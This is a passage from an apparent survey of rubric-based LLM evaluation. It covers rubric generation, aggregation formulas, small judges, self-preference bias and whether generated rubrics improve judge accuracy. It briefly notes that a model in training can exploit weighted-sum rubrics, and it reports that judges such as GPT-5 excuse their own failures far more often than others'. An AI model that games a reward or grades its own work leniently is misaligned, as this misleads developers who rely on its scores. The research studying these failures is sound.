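| Rubrics for 20 similar questions, with reasoning before writing | 0.495 | 0.374 |
| Rubrics for 20 similar questions, without reasoning | 0.545 | 0.408 |
| Physicians' own rubric | 1 | 0.366 |

Choosing *similar* questions accounts for only part of the increase from 0.426 to 0.545. The generator reasoned before writing when it was given random examples, so the fair comparison is between 0.466 and 0.495. Turning the reasoning off produced most of the remaining improvement.

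One case in the paper suggests why even random examples helped. A woman in labour at a small rural health post asks what to do if there are complications. The rubric that Qwen3-14B wrote from the question alone has ten criteria, five of which take off points for things a good answer should do. One takes off 5 points if the answer "avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care". The positive criteria add up to 17 points and the reversed ones subtract 17, so an answer that did everything right would score 0. The average score of −0.035 suggests that such reversals were common. With similar rubrics to copy from, the generator made this mistake in one criterion out of twelve.

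The examples also improved the content. The rubric for the woman in labour now covered preparing for transport and having a trained attendant watch for danger signs. Across all questions, the share of the physicians' criteria with no close match among the generated criteria fell from 56% to 41%, at the stricter of two similarity thresholds. But the generated criteria repeated each other more often, and even the better rubric lacked some of the physicians' most specific penalties, such as one for recommending manoeuvres that a woman in labour can't perform on herself.

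The physicians' rubric isn't a perfect reference either. It awards 7 points for saying that light pressure may help in a prolonged labour, but deducts 10 for recommending light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions. A generated rubric that scored this advice correctly would correlate somewhat less with the physicians' rubric.

The two trained generators show the risk of copying the form of expert rubrics. Fine-tuning produced criteria that shared many words with the physicians' criteria but matched their meaning less closely than criteria generated from the question alone. Reinforcement learning gave the lowest correlation of all. Retrieval works better here, but it needs expert rubrics for related questions, which most fields don't have.

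### Searching the documents

Some tasks come with documents that contain the facts a good answer needs. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, study due diligence, the checking of contracts and accounts before a company makes a deal. In one of their examples, a report mentions seven retention awards worth $1.85 million, while the attached schedule lists six worth $1.775 million. A good rubric would require the reviewer to flag the discrepancy, but nobody could write that criterion from the instruction alone.

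Their generator, GPT-5.6-Sol, goes through the documents in five ways:

- It proposes criteria freely, in four separate runs.
- It works through the contracts one provision at a time.
- It follows each person, company or other entity from document to document.
- It takes the stated facts and asks whether the finished analysis should reflect them.
- It returns to criteria it has already written and adds missing figures, dates or references.

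Karkehabadi and colleagues tested this on four tasks with expert rubrics of 58 to 73 criteria. The searches produced 336 to 478 candidates per task, which matched 87.6% of the expert criteria on average. Adding a new type of search raised rubric recall by 6 to 10 percentage points, whereas generating more criteria with the existing types raised it by at most 1.5.

Four hundred criteria are too many for a usable rubric, so Karkehabadi and colleagues ranked the candidates by their average similarity to their five nearest neighbours, assuming that important points recur. The top 60 matched only 34.9% of the expert criteria. A selection procedure with access to the expert rubric needed no more than 60 candidates to reach the full 87.6%. The pool therefore already contained most of what the short rubric lacked, and Karkehabadi and colleagues conclude that selection is now a larger obstacle than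 generation.

This may reflect the ranking rule more than selection in general. A rule that rewards similarity to other candidates will tend to rank near-duplicates high and unusual criteria low. A single call to the same model, with no pool or ranking, matched about 78% of the expert criteria, while the ranked list matched 72% even when it was 200 criteria long. However, having a model prune the candidates lowered the combined measure of recall and precision by 0.098, while filtering with the similarity rule raised it by 0.066.

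The exact figures are provisional because all four test tasks come from one field, and GPT-5.6-Sol both wrote the criteria and decided which ones matched, with no human check. It is still useful to distinguish criteria that were never generated from those that were dropped during selection, because the two problems leave the same gap in a short rubric but need different remedies.

### What people preferred

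Preferences are much cheaper to collect than expert rubrics, but they don't include reasons, so the generator must infer what might explain each choice.

In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) show a model a task and several answers ranked by preference, and the model writes two kinds of criteria. Hard rules, such as a word limit, come directly from the task, while principles describe more general qualities that the better answers have and the worse ones lack. The same model then judges the answers using the rubric. If its verdict on a pair disagrees with the recorded preference, they discard the rubric for that pair. They then train an 8-billion-parameter model on the remaining rubrics to write criteria from the task alone, without sample answers.

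They trained a judge in the same way. Together, the trained generator and judge averaged 70.1% across a set of preference benchmarks. The same base model averaged 57.7% when it did both jobs without this training. Because the judge improved too, it is unknown how much of the gain came from better rubrics.

The consistency filter is good at removing misleading rubrics but not incomplete ones. Like any test of preference accuracy, it keeps a rubric with one useful criterion and several serious omissions if the judge still picks the right answer.

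Some of the recorded preferences didn't come from people. For the science and medical questions, Liu and colleagues ranked answers with two reward models, which are trained to predict human preferences. For some of the instruction-following data, programs checked whether answers met the constraints. A medical criterion in this dataset may therefore explain why a reward model ranked one answer above another, and any bias in that model may carry over into the criterion.

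Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, used expert preferences throughout. They collected 5,651 pairs of long research reports, and three experts from a pool of 16 compared each pair, with the majority deciding. They then trained a generator by reinforcement learning:

1. The generator writes several rubrics for a research question.
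2. A judge scores both reports with each rubric, marking every criterion from 1 to 10.
3. A rubric earns +1 if the report that the experts preferred gets the higher score, and −1 if it doesn't.
4. Another model adds marks for coherence and coverage, and a rubric in the wrong format loses a point.

On test pairs that the generator hadn't seen, preference accuracy depended mostly on the third step. These results are for a generator built on Qwen3-30B-A3B:

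| How the generator learned | Preference accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training, only a prompt | 58.54% |
| Fine-tuning on rubrics by GPT-5 | 59.58% |
| Reinforcement learning from another model's marks | 61.50% |
| Reinforcement learning from expert preferences | 64.81% |
| Reinforcement learning from both | 65.68% |

A stronger model was no substitute for a trained rubric generator. GPT-5 reached 60.80% with rubrics it wrote itself and 60.28% when it scored the reports without rubrics. The test set has about 565 pairs, so the difference between the last two rows of the table is about five pairs and may be due to chance. The seven-point gap between the best generator and the untrained one is less likely to be due to chance.

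The generator matched the majority of three experts 65.68% of the time, which probably leaves it more room to improve than Lv and colleagues suggest. They treat 71.4%, the rate at which any two experts agreed with each other, as a practical upper bound, but a majority is more predictable than a single expert. All three experts agreed on 57.8% of pairs and two of the three agreed on the rest, so the average expert matched the majority label about 86% of the time. That figure is somewhat high because each expert's own vote helped to decide the majority. A fourth expert would probably match the majority between 71% and 86% of the time.

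The way Lv and colleagues chose the reports also limits what the generator can learn. Before the experts saw any reports, a filtering step removed those with evident factual errors or disorganised citations and kept the two best for each question. The generator can learn about subtle differences from these close comparisons. But a criterion for catching a glaring factual error rarely helps to predict the experts' choice, so training does little to encourage such criteria. Lv and colleagues then trained a research agent against the learned rubrics. It scored 49.3 on a benchmark of research reports, compared with 43.4 for the same agent trained against GPT-5's rubrics. But that benchmark rates comprehensiveness, depth, instruction following and readability, so a report with factual errors could still score well.

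## How a judge applies the criteria and turns verdicts into a score

The same rubric can give one answer different scores, depending on whether the judge sees the criteria one at a time or all together, and on whether a formula or the judge itself combines the verdicts. Scores also vary by chance. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), a judge gave three independent verdicts on the same medical answers and criteria, and any two verdicts agreed 94.6% of the time on average. At that rate, if disagreements are independent across criteria, two gradings of an answer on a ten-criterion rubric will differ on at least one criterion about 43% of the time.

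### One criterion at a time, or all at once

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents an open-source grading library that calls the judge separately for each criterion. This is meant to prevent halo effects, where a good impression of one quality raises the marks for others. Twenty criteria need twenty calls, each with the same task and answer, although caching the shared text reduces the cost. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) instead puts as many as 77 criteria in one request, so that the judge has the complete answer in view for every verdict. Separate calls can also include the complete answer, so the clearer advantage of batching is its lower cost.

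With batching, early verdicts can affect later ones. *RocketEval* (Wei, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by putting a checklist's questions into one conversation, filling in the earlier answers with either all "yes" or all "no", and checking whether the judge's next verdict changed. The verdict changed more often when more answers came before it, and smaller models tended to be less consistent.

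Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, measured how much editing a rubric affects a model judge's agreement with people. The human raters had used the original rubrics, while the two model judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, used edited versions. They graded student essays and model answers to 50 InFoBench instructions. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is roughly the share of answer pairs that people and the judge ranked in the same order minus the share they ranked in opposite orders, adjusted for ties.

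On InFoBench's yes/no questions, the judges agreed with people far more when each question had its own call than when all the questions were batched into one. GPT-4o's agreement was 0.464 with separate calls and 0.167 with batching, and Llama's figures were almost the same. Batching biased the judges heavily towards "yes". The results on essays were less clear. Llama agreed significantly better with people on 11 of 13 quality ratings when it judged them separately, and significantly worse on none. GPT-4o did better with separate calls on six ratings and with batching on four.

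Separate calls therefore look like the safer default for checklists. But both judges date from 2024, and a newer model may handle a long list better.

### Adding examples and context

Huynh and colleagues also tried a fuller edit of the essay rubrics. They kept the separate calls, added background about the task, and included three graded essays of high, middling and low quality. GPT-4o's agreement with people rose on all 13 ratings, including from 0.452 to 0.554 for word choice. Llama improved on two ratings, got worse on three and showed no clear change on the rest. Because the edit added the background and the examples together, we can't tell from the study which of them helped GPT-4o.

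The same edit made no significant difference on InFoBench, compared with separate calls alone. Huynh and colleagues point out that the essay examples answered the same question as the essay being graded, while the InFoBench examples had different instructions and therefore different checklist questions. This is a general problem for instance-specific rubrics, because a new task has new criteria and nobody has yet graded any answers against them.

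Examples are easier to supply when many answers share one rubric. Rao and Callison-Burch used Gemini 3 Flash to grade students' chemistry answers against fixed criteria, and adding five graded examples raised its accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7%. More examples don't always help. Cutting the original essay rubrics from 10 to 18 examples down to three lowered GPT-4o's agreement on two essay questions but raised it on a third.

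### A sum of verdicts, or one overall score

Researchers call it explicit aggregation when a formula combines the verdicts, and implicit aggregation when the judge reads the rubric and then gives one overall score. A prompt in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) is a simple example of implicit aggregation. The judge answers every checklist question with yes or no and then chooses a score from 1 to 5, where 4 means that the answer is good and meets most of the criteria. The score doesn't have to follow from the yes/no answers, and judges can interpret "most" differently.

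Explicit aggregation makes the score easy to check, but *ExecRubrics* (2026) points out that the usual weighted sum assumes criteria contribute independently and linearly. Enough small merits can therefore make up for a serious fault, and a model in training can exploit this. A judge that gives an overall score instead could decide that one dangerous instruction outweighs everything else, but it could also overlook that instruction.

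People's overall marks don't closely follow a simple count of "yes" answers. For InFoBench, experts gave each model response an overall mark from 1 to 5 and also answered its checklist questions. The rank correlation between the overall marks and the share of "yes" answers was only a little over 0.5. Some questions may have mattered more to the experts than others, or the experts may have noticed things the checklist didn't cover.

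The study doesn't settle whether model judges do better by giving an overall score or by answering separate yes/no questions. GPT-4o's agreement with people was 0.536 on overall scores and 0.464 on yes/no answers, but each figure is based on a different set of human ratings. A fairer test would compare both methods with the same set.

### Weights, penalties and criteria that don't apply

Even with explicit aggregation, the choice of formula can decide which answer wins. Here are two answers to the mould question, with the same verdicts combined in two ways:

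| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the reader to find and stop the source of the damp | 5 | met | not met |
| Explains when the job needs a professional | 3 | not met | met |
| Recommends opening a window while cleaning | 1 | met | met |
| Stays under 200 words | 1 | not met | met |
| **Weighted score** | | **0.6** | **0.5** |
| **Share of criteria met** | | **0.5** | **0.75** |

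Weighting the criteria changes the winner from answer B to answer A. The weighted result seems right here, because mould comes back if the damp stays.

*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) uses a stricter scoring method. Its rubrics contain hard rules, which an answer meets or fails, and principles, which the judge marks from 0 to 100. An answer that meets more hard rules always scores higher, and the principles only order answers that meet the same number. If the word limit were the only hard rule in the table, answer B would win however good answer A was otherwise. That makes sense if the user asked for fewer than 200 words, but not if the generator made up the limit. For mechanical checks, the judge can write and run a short program instead of relying on its own reading.

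Rao and Callison-Burch subtract penalties, as in the usual formula, and set any negative result to 0. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead turns each penalty into a criterion that an answer meets by avoiding the fault. Within one rubric, both methods put answers in the same order, apart from ties among those that the first method sets to 0, but the scores can be very different. Suppose the mould rubric includes the penalty of −5 for mixing bleach with ammonia, and a chatbot replies only "Sorry, I can't help with that". This reply meets the word limit and avoids the fault, so it scores 1/10, or 0.1, by the first method and 6/15, or 0.4, by the second. The difference matters if a developer sets a pass mark or averages scores over many tasks.

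Penalties can also vary in degree. In *An Inspectable LLM Council*, the judge scores each criterion from 0 to 4 and multiplies the score by the criterion's weight. In the paper's worked example, an answer earns 50 of 60 possible points, but a fault with a weight of −10 gets a score of 3 and takes off 30, which leaves 20 of 60, or 33.3 out of 100. If the judge had given the fault a 2, the final score would have been 50, so a one-point change in the score for a heavily weighted fault has a large effect.

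Sometimes a judge can't tell whether an answer meets a criterion, or the criterion doesn't apply. Autorubric allows a "cannot assess" verdict, and the developer can leave the criterion out, count it as zero, give partial credit or treat it as a failure. Suppose the mould rubric has another criterion, with a weight of 3, that any product the answer names is safe for painted walls. Answer A names no product. If the criterion is left out, A keeps its score of 0.6. If it counts as zero, A gets 6/13, or 0.46, the same score as if it had recommended a product that strips paint. Leaving the criterion out seems fairer, but then an answer can get full marks without naming a product.

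*AsymmetryZero* (2026) has several judges vote on each criterion, which reduces the effect of a single odd verdict. A criterion passes only with a strict majority, and the whole answer passes if its weighted total reaches a set threshold.

The formula may matter less on average than these examples suggest. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and verdicts fixed and changed only how they were combined. It compared importance ratings from the generator, a hierarchy of criteria, and the correlation-based weights from recursive rubric decomposition. Neither the hierarchy nor the correlation-based weights gave a consistent improvement, although the weights had helped in Shen and colleagues' own test. Developers probably gain more from better criteria than from a better formula, as long as the formula doesn't let a dangerous answer through.

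### A small judge with a strong model's checklist

Developers repeat grading more often than any other step, so a cheap judge saves a lot of money. RocketEval uses GPT-4o to write a checklist once per task and a much smaller model to answer the checklist's questions.

Wei and colleagues first looked at why small judges do badly. They asked Qwen2-1.5B to analyse answers and give each an overall score. They then converted its scores into comparisons between answers, which agreed with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 36.4% of the time. When the model read an analysis by GPT-4o before scoring, agreement rose to 58.2%. It could turn a good analysis into a reasonable score but couldn't produce the analysis itself. It also gave conflicting answers to more than half of the checklist questions when asked three times.

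RocketEval deals with both problems in four steps:

1. GPT-4o reads the task and a reference answer and writes 5 to 10 yes/no questions. The prompt tells it to include facts such as correct values. One task asks for the date 15 days after Christmas 2024, and the checklist asks whether the response includes "Jan 9 2025".
2. The small judge answers each question in a separate call.
3. The method uses the probabilities of the judge's possible replies instead of its final word. If "yes" has a probability of 0.45 and "no" has 0.30, the question scores 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30), or 0.6. An unsure verdict therefore counts for less than a confident one.
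4. The answer's score is the average over all questions.

If people or a strong model have already rated some answers, RocketEval can also learn how much each question should count. A statistical model learns to predict the ratings from the question scores, and RocketEval blends its prediction with the simple average. The prediction gets more weight when the ratings are well spread out, because the model can learn little from ratings that are all similar. For an engineering problem about a pressurised cylinder, equal weighting would have given each of the seven questions a weight of 0.143. The learned weights included 0.296 for the question about the radial stress and 0.069 for the one about finding the radius from the diameter.

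Wei and colleagues compared judges' verdicts with human choices on MT-Bench. People could prefer either answer or call a tie, so guessing would match them about 33% of the time. The table shows how often each judge agreed with people. The middle column gives results for using the same six general questions, about qualities such as relevance and depth, on every task.

| Judge | One overall score | Six fixed questions | GPT-4o's checklist |
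|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 55.6% | 46.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 37.9% | 43.9% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 31.1% | 46.5% | 60.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32.6% | 36.5% | 33.6% |

GPT-4o reached 66.6% with overall scores, and people agreed with each other 64.7% of the time. The middle column shows that splitting the judgement into questions wasn't enough by itself, since Llama 3 8B did worse with the fixed questions than with an overall score. The small judges needed questions that contained task-specific information from GPT-4o. Even with those questions, Llama 3.2 1B did no better than guessing, so a judge needs some minimum ability to use a good checklist.

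Learned weights helped less. They raised agreement with people for 5 of the 13 small judges and lowered it for the other 8.

The paper's best-known result is a rank correlation of 0.965 between Gemma 2 2B's ranking of 12 models and the human ranking from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous answers. This is consistent with the 57.9% in the table because the ranking averages over all the tasks in WildBench, so many individual mistakes cancel out. A judge like this could be good enough to compare models but too unreliable to decide whether one patient got safe advice.

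WildBench's own method ends in one overall score, so comparing it with RocketEval indirectly tests explicit aggregation. RocketEval produced a better ranking for 10 of the 13 small judges, but it also used separate calls and probabilities, so the improvement may not come from the averaging.

Grading 1,000 models on WildBench would have cost about $3,400 with GPT-4o as the judge and $71 with Llama 3 8B, including the checklists. But Llama 3 8B relies on checklist questions written by GPT-4o, so any factual error or omission in them carries over into its verdicts.

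Later work suggests that using probabilities may improve a judge's verdicts only slightly. *Small Language Models as Judges* had Qwen3-1.7B apply science rubrics and compared its verdicts with GPT-4o's. The two matched 52.3% of the time when Qwen3-1.7B wrote its verdict and 53.8% when the researchers used its probabilities instead. A probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity, raised agreement to 74.6%. The model apparently had useful information about the criteria that its yes/no answers didn't reflect.

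Using a judge's probabilities as scores can also override the weights a developer gives to criteria. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies scores calculated as the log probability of "yes" minus the log probability of "no", which have no upper limit. Suppose the word limit and clear writing have equal weight, but a judge gives +10 to answers that meet the word limit and −10 to those that don't, and only +2 and −2 for clear writing. The word limit then has five times as much influence on the total score.

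Rescaling the scores so that every criterion has the same gap can make the ranking less accurate. When Fan and colleagues tried this with Mistral-7B, using the true labels, the share of answer groups in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because stretching the scores of an uncertain criterion also stretches its noise. Plain yes/no verdicts did much worse, at 31.4%, partly because they produced many ties, which counted as errors. Limiting only the most extreme differences worked best among the methods they compared.

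### Judges that pass their own answers

A judge may also apply criteria more generously to some models than to others. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested whether judges favour their own answers. The models wrote none of the criteria, which came from checkable instructions such as "no commas", tests for computer code, and HealthBench, where physicians wrote them. Any bias therefore comes from how the judge applies the criteria, not from what a model might leave out when writing them.

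The measure starts with criteria that an answer really fails. The overestimation rate $O(J, G)$ is the share of these that judge $J$ wrongly decides in favour of model $G$. For a penalty criterion, this means missing a fault that is there. A lenient judge has a high rate for everyone, so Pombal and colleagues divide its rate for its own answers by its average rate for models from other families:

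$$\text{self-preference ratio} = \frac{O(J, J)}{\text{average of } O(J, G) \text{ over unrelated models } G}$$

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On HealthBench, GPT-5 wrongly excused 8.3% of its own failures and 5.4% of those by unrelated models, which gives a ratio of 1.54. Of the 12 judges tested, six had ratios clearly above 1, four had ratios clearly below 1, and two showed no clear difference.

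To measure how much judges favor their own outputs, Pombal and colleagues compared each judge's scores with reference scores and corrected for the judge's overall leniency. GPT-5 gave its own outputs 4.6 extra points out of 100, and Gemma 3 4B gave its own 10.9. The reference scores of the second-best and fourth-best models differed by only 4.4 points, so a bias this large can change a ranking.

The HealthBench reference is a majority vote of five models, so the judge may have been right in some of the cases counted as errors. The vote also includes models from every judge's family, which can hide bias. GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67 when Pombal and colleagues left out the model from its family.

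The coding results don't have this problem, because running the code shows whether it passes a test. GPT-5 wrongly marked as passed 38.0% of the tests its own code had failed, but only 1.9% of those that unrelated models' code had failed, a ratio of about 20. Part of the reason is that a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot. But the ratio was still 5.5 when GPT-5 was compared only with Claude Sonnet 4.5, on tests that both had failed. This needn't be favouritism, since a model that misunderstood a problem when it wrote the code may misunderstand it again when it judges the result.

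Pombal and colleagues estimated how much each property of a HealthBench criterion increased a judge's extra leniency towards its own outputs. Penalty criteria raised the odds of a wrongly favourable verdict by about 8%. The subject of the conversation mattered more. The odds roughly doubled for emergency referrals and global health, and rose about 6.5-fold for the communication theme, though that last estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 1.1 to 38. Whether a criterion tested accuracy, completeness or writing quality made no detectable difference.

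A panel of judges helps only partly. A majority vote of five models from different families reduced the ratio for GPT-5's code from about 20 to 4.2, but the improvements on the checkable instructions were too small to be sure of. The judges also tended to make the same mistakes, which voting can't correct when most of them are wrong.

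## Whether generated criteria make verdicts more accurate

Researchers test whether a generated rubric helps by comparing a judge's verdicts, with and without it, against human judgments of the same answers. Rubrics a model wrote from the task alone lowered a judge's accuracy by 16 percentage points in one study and raised it by 19 in another. Expert rubrics did far better in the main test that includes them, but that test uses answer pairs chosen to mislead judges.

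### Using checklists only when the judge is unsure

Furuhashi and colleagues asked whether a judge needs a checklist for every answer. GPT-4o wrote the checklists with TICK's prompt, with the similar basic prompt described earlier, and with four variations on the basic prompt. The eight judges were GPT-4o and seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

The human verdicts came from two datasets. LLMBar supplied 885 pairs of answers, some written to mislead model judges, and people agreed on the better answer more than 90% of the time. InFoBench supplied 250 single answers with overall marks from three experts, who agreed much less.

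For pairs, the selective method works like this:

1. The judge compares the two answers ten times without a checklist, five times in each order.
2. The researchers count the votes for the less popular answer. A count of 0 means that the judge was consistent, and 5 means an even split.
3. If the count reaches a set threshold, the judge compares the answers again with a checklist.

For single answers, the researchers used the spread of the ten marks instead of the vote count.

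On the pairs, selective use helped significantly in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and prompt. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B improved with all six prompts, Qwen2.5 7B with five and Qwen2.5 32B with three, while the other four judges didn't improve significantly with any. Chance alone would produce two or three significant results in 48 tests, so the benefit is probably real for some judges. But the tests use the same pairs, so the 20 results aren't independent.

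On single answers, selective use didn't help significantly in any of the 48 combinations. This could be partly because the experts' marks were noisy and there were only 250 answers, which makes a small improvement hard to detect.

Using a checklist for every pair was usually better than never using one. Using no checklist was the worst setting for six of the eight judges. GPT-4o was one of the exceptions, and its worst setting was the self-revised checklist. When the judges graded single answers, the basic prompt's checklists gave the worst results for four of the eight, worse than no checklist.

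Furuhashi and colleagues removed checklist questions one at a time to identify the 204 that had moved Qwen2.5 7B furthest from the human verdicts. They considered 177 of these questions reasonable. In one task, the answer had to name the programming language used in a short piece of code, and the checklist included whether the answer recognised the "printf" function as characteristic of C. Qwen2.5 7B agreed less with people when it used this checklist, probably because an answer can correctly say "C" without mentioning the function.

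### Rubrics that made judges worse

*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* reports the clearest case of generated rubrics making verdicts less accurate. Shen and colleagues tested two judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, on 350 JudgeBench pairs and 10,200 pairs from PPE, a collection of human preferences from Chatbot Arena. Each judge wrote the rubrics it used. PPE better measures agreement with people, because JudgeBench mostly tests correctness. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

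| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama, JudgeBench | Llama, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| From the task alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| From the task and sample answers, in one pass | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| Recursive decomposition with adjusted weights | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

Rubrics written from the task alone lowered both judges' accuracy by at least 10 points on both datasets. Rubrics written with sample answers avoided most of that loss, but on human preferences both judges still did slightly better with no rubric. Only recursive decomposition, the splitting and filtering method described earlier, improved on the judges' accuracy without a rubric in all four tests.

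The way the judge applied the criteria may be part of the explanation. Without a rubric, it could compare the two answers directly. With one, it saw only a single answer and a single criterion, without the task, and was told to ignore its own knowledge. The generator was also told not to answer the question in its criteria. If the judge can't use its knowledge and the rubric doesn't contain the correct answer, nothing checks whether the answer being graded is right. In one JudgeBench example, a legal question with ten options, even the refined rubric has no criterion about which option is chosen.

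But the judge had the same restrictions when it used the better rubrics, so the restrictions can't be the whole explanation. The criteria written from the task alone must also have been worse at separating the answers.

Ties may also account for some of the drop. In this method, an answer wins only if its score is strictly higher, so a tie may count as an error. If 25% of the JudgeBench pairs had tied and GPT-4o had chosen correctly in 57% of the others, about its accuracy without a rubric, it would have scored 42.9%. In that case, the rubrics would have left many pairs tied but not made the judge less accurate on the rest. Near-ties are common elsewhere. When Tkachenko and colleagues scored RubricBench pairs with rubrics from six generation methods, between 38% and 54% of the comparisons had scores no more than 0.10 apart.

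### No rubric, a generated rubric and an expert rubric

RubricBench lets researchers compare all three conditions on the same pairs. Zhang and colleagues started from three public datasets, HelpSteer3, PPE and RewardBench 2, and kept a pair only if it met at least one of these conditions:

- The instruction has several requirements, which may include unstated ones.
- The worse answer looks better, because it is at least 1.5 times as long, is better formatted, or sounds more confident or professional.
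- The final answer isn't enough to decide which response is better. To find such pairs, the researchers had judge models write out their reasoning and looked for at least two different kinds of error, such as invented steps or contradictions.

Of the 1,147 pairs that remained, 36.5% are general chat, 23.9% coding, 23.8% STEM reasoning, 8.8% instruction following and 7.0% safety. Nine annotators wrote the expert rubrics. Two people independently drafted each rubric, and a senior reviewer merged the drafts, keeping only the criteria they agreed on. Most of the rubrics have four to six yes/no criteria.

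Seven judges then compared the answers in each pair with no rubric, with a rubric they wrote themselves, and with the expert rubric. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which they chose the answer that people preferred.

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Expert rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
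| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

DeepSeek's accuracy rose 19 points when it used its own rubrics, but it had started 11 points below chance. The other judges gained between 1.6 and 6.5 points from theirs. Replacing the judges' own rubrics with the experts' added another 22 to 28 points for every judge.

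Comparing a judge's own rubrics with expert rubrics is more informative than comparing its own rubrics with no rubric, because only the criteria change. Adding a rubric where there was none also requires the judge to rule on every criterion for both answers, and justify each ruling, before it chooses. Some of the gain from generated rubrics may therefore come from this more methodical reading.

In a later study, *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a stronger judge, GPT-5.4, did not benefit from generating its own rubric. Its accuracy on RubricBench was 61.1% with no rubric and 60.3% with its own. The results by subject explain some of the difference between judges. In the table, the DeepSeek figures are from Zhang and colleagues and the GPT-5.4 figures are from Sun and colleagues.

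| Subject | DeepSeek V3.2, no rubric | DeepSeek V3.2, own | DeepSeek V3.2, expert | GPT-5.4, no rubric | GPT-5.4, own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | 26.5 | 61.3 | 79.7 | 53.1 | 55.9 |
| Instruction following | 32.3 | 62.9 | 71.0 | 66.1 | 71.0 |
| Coding | 46.9 | 58.7 | 92.6 | 64.9 | 60.1 |
| STEM reasoning | 56.0 | 55.6 | 89.2 | 69.6 | 65.6 |

Generated rubrics helped both judges with chat and instruction following, where listing the user's requirements can stop a judge from rewarding the longer or smoother answer. They didn't help either judge with STEM questions. A judge that can't identify the correct solution is unlikely to write a criterion that does. GPT-5.4 did worse on both STEM and coding with its own rubrics. The combined drop was about 24 of nearly 550 pairs, which could be partly chance.

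### More generated criteria don't close the gap

Zhang and colleagues found that sampling more rubrics per task did little to improve accuracy. GPT-4o mini chose the preferred answer 48.0% of the time with four rubrics and 46.8% with 32, while Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57% regardless of the number. Repeatedly refining the rubrics didn't help much either. Over two rounds, GPT-4o mini fell from 46.7% to 45.7%, while Gemini 3 Flash went from 58.0% to 58.6% and then to 58.2%.

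Adding expert criteria did help. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with two criteria drawn at random from each expert rubric and 85.3% with up to eight. GPT-4o mini's score rose from 64.5% to 72.7% with the same change.

The result with two criteria suggests that omissions aren't the only problem. Most expert rubrics have at least four criteria, so drawing two at random often leaves out half or more, yet Gemini 3 Flash did 17 points better with those two than with its own full rubric. Rubrics generated with the same prompt matched nearly half of the expert criteria in Zhang and colleagues' matching test, so they didn't obviously cover less than the two expert criteria did. The unmatched criteria may have outweighed the useful ones. The matched criteria may also have been mostly obvious requirements that both answers met, which couldn't help the judge choose between them.

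A small test with human judges also suggests that the problem is the generated criteria rather than the judge's ability to apply them. Two people judged 100 of the pairs, with 92% accuracy using the expert rubrics and 61% using rubrics written by Gemini. Gemini's own accuracy was 83% and 54%, respectively. The people didn't judge any pairs without a rubric, so we can't tell how much of their 31-point difference arose because the expert rubrics helped and how much because the generated ones hurt.

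Refinement can make a good rubric worse. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, used reports about security weaknesses that they had planted in simulated cloud systems, so they knew which reports were correct. With a hand-written checklist, 97% of the correct reports passed. After a model reviewed and revised the checklist, only 6% did, because the model had added requirements that weren't part of the task, such as advice on fixing the weaknesses. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clarifying rubrics without human labels made judges agree more with each other but no more with people.

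Human preferences can show a generator which criteria matter. Sun and colleagues used about 36,600 answer pairs with recorded preferences. A model proposed criteria that separated the preferred answer from the rejected one in each pair, and these went into a shared bank. Training then fitted a weight for each criterion and a selector that picks relevant criteria for a new task without seeing the answers. To compare answers $a$ and $b$ to task $x$, the method computes

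$$F(x, a, b) = \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\, w_i\, z_i(x, a, b)$$

where $\alpha_i(x)$ is the relevance of criterion $i$ to the task, $w_i$ is its learned weight, and $z_i$ runs from −1.25 to 1.25 according to how strongly the judge favours $a$ on that criterion. Answer $a$ wins if $F$ is positive. After each round of training, the method looks for pairs that it got wrong or only just right, and adds criteria to separate them.

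With six of these criteria per task, GPT-OSS-120B reached 82.8% on RubricBench, compared with 59.0% with its own rubrics and 83.1% with the experts'. A model can therefore write useful criteria if it has enough evidence about what people prefer. However, the training pairs came from HelpSteer3, also a source for RubricBench. Sun and colleagues removed overlapping text, but the remaining tasks and preferences may still resemble those in the test, so the method might do worse on unfamiliar material.

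### Errors that remain with an expert rubric

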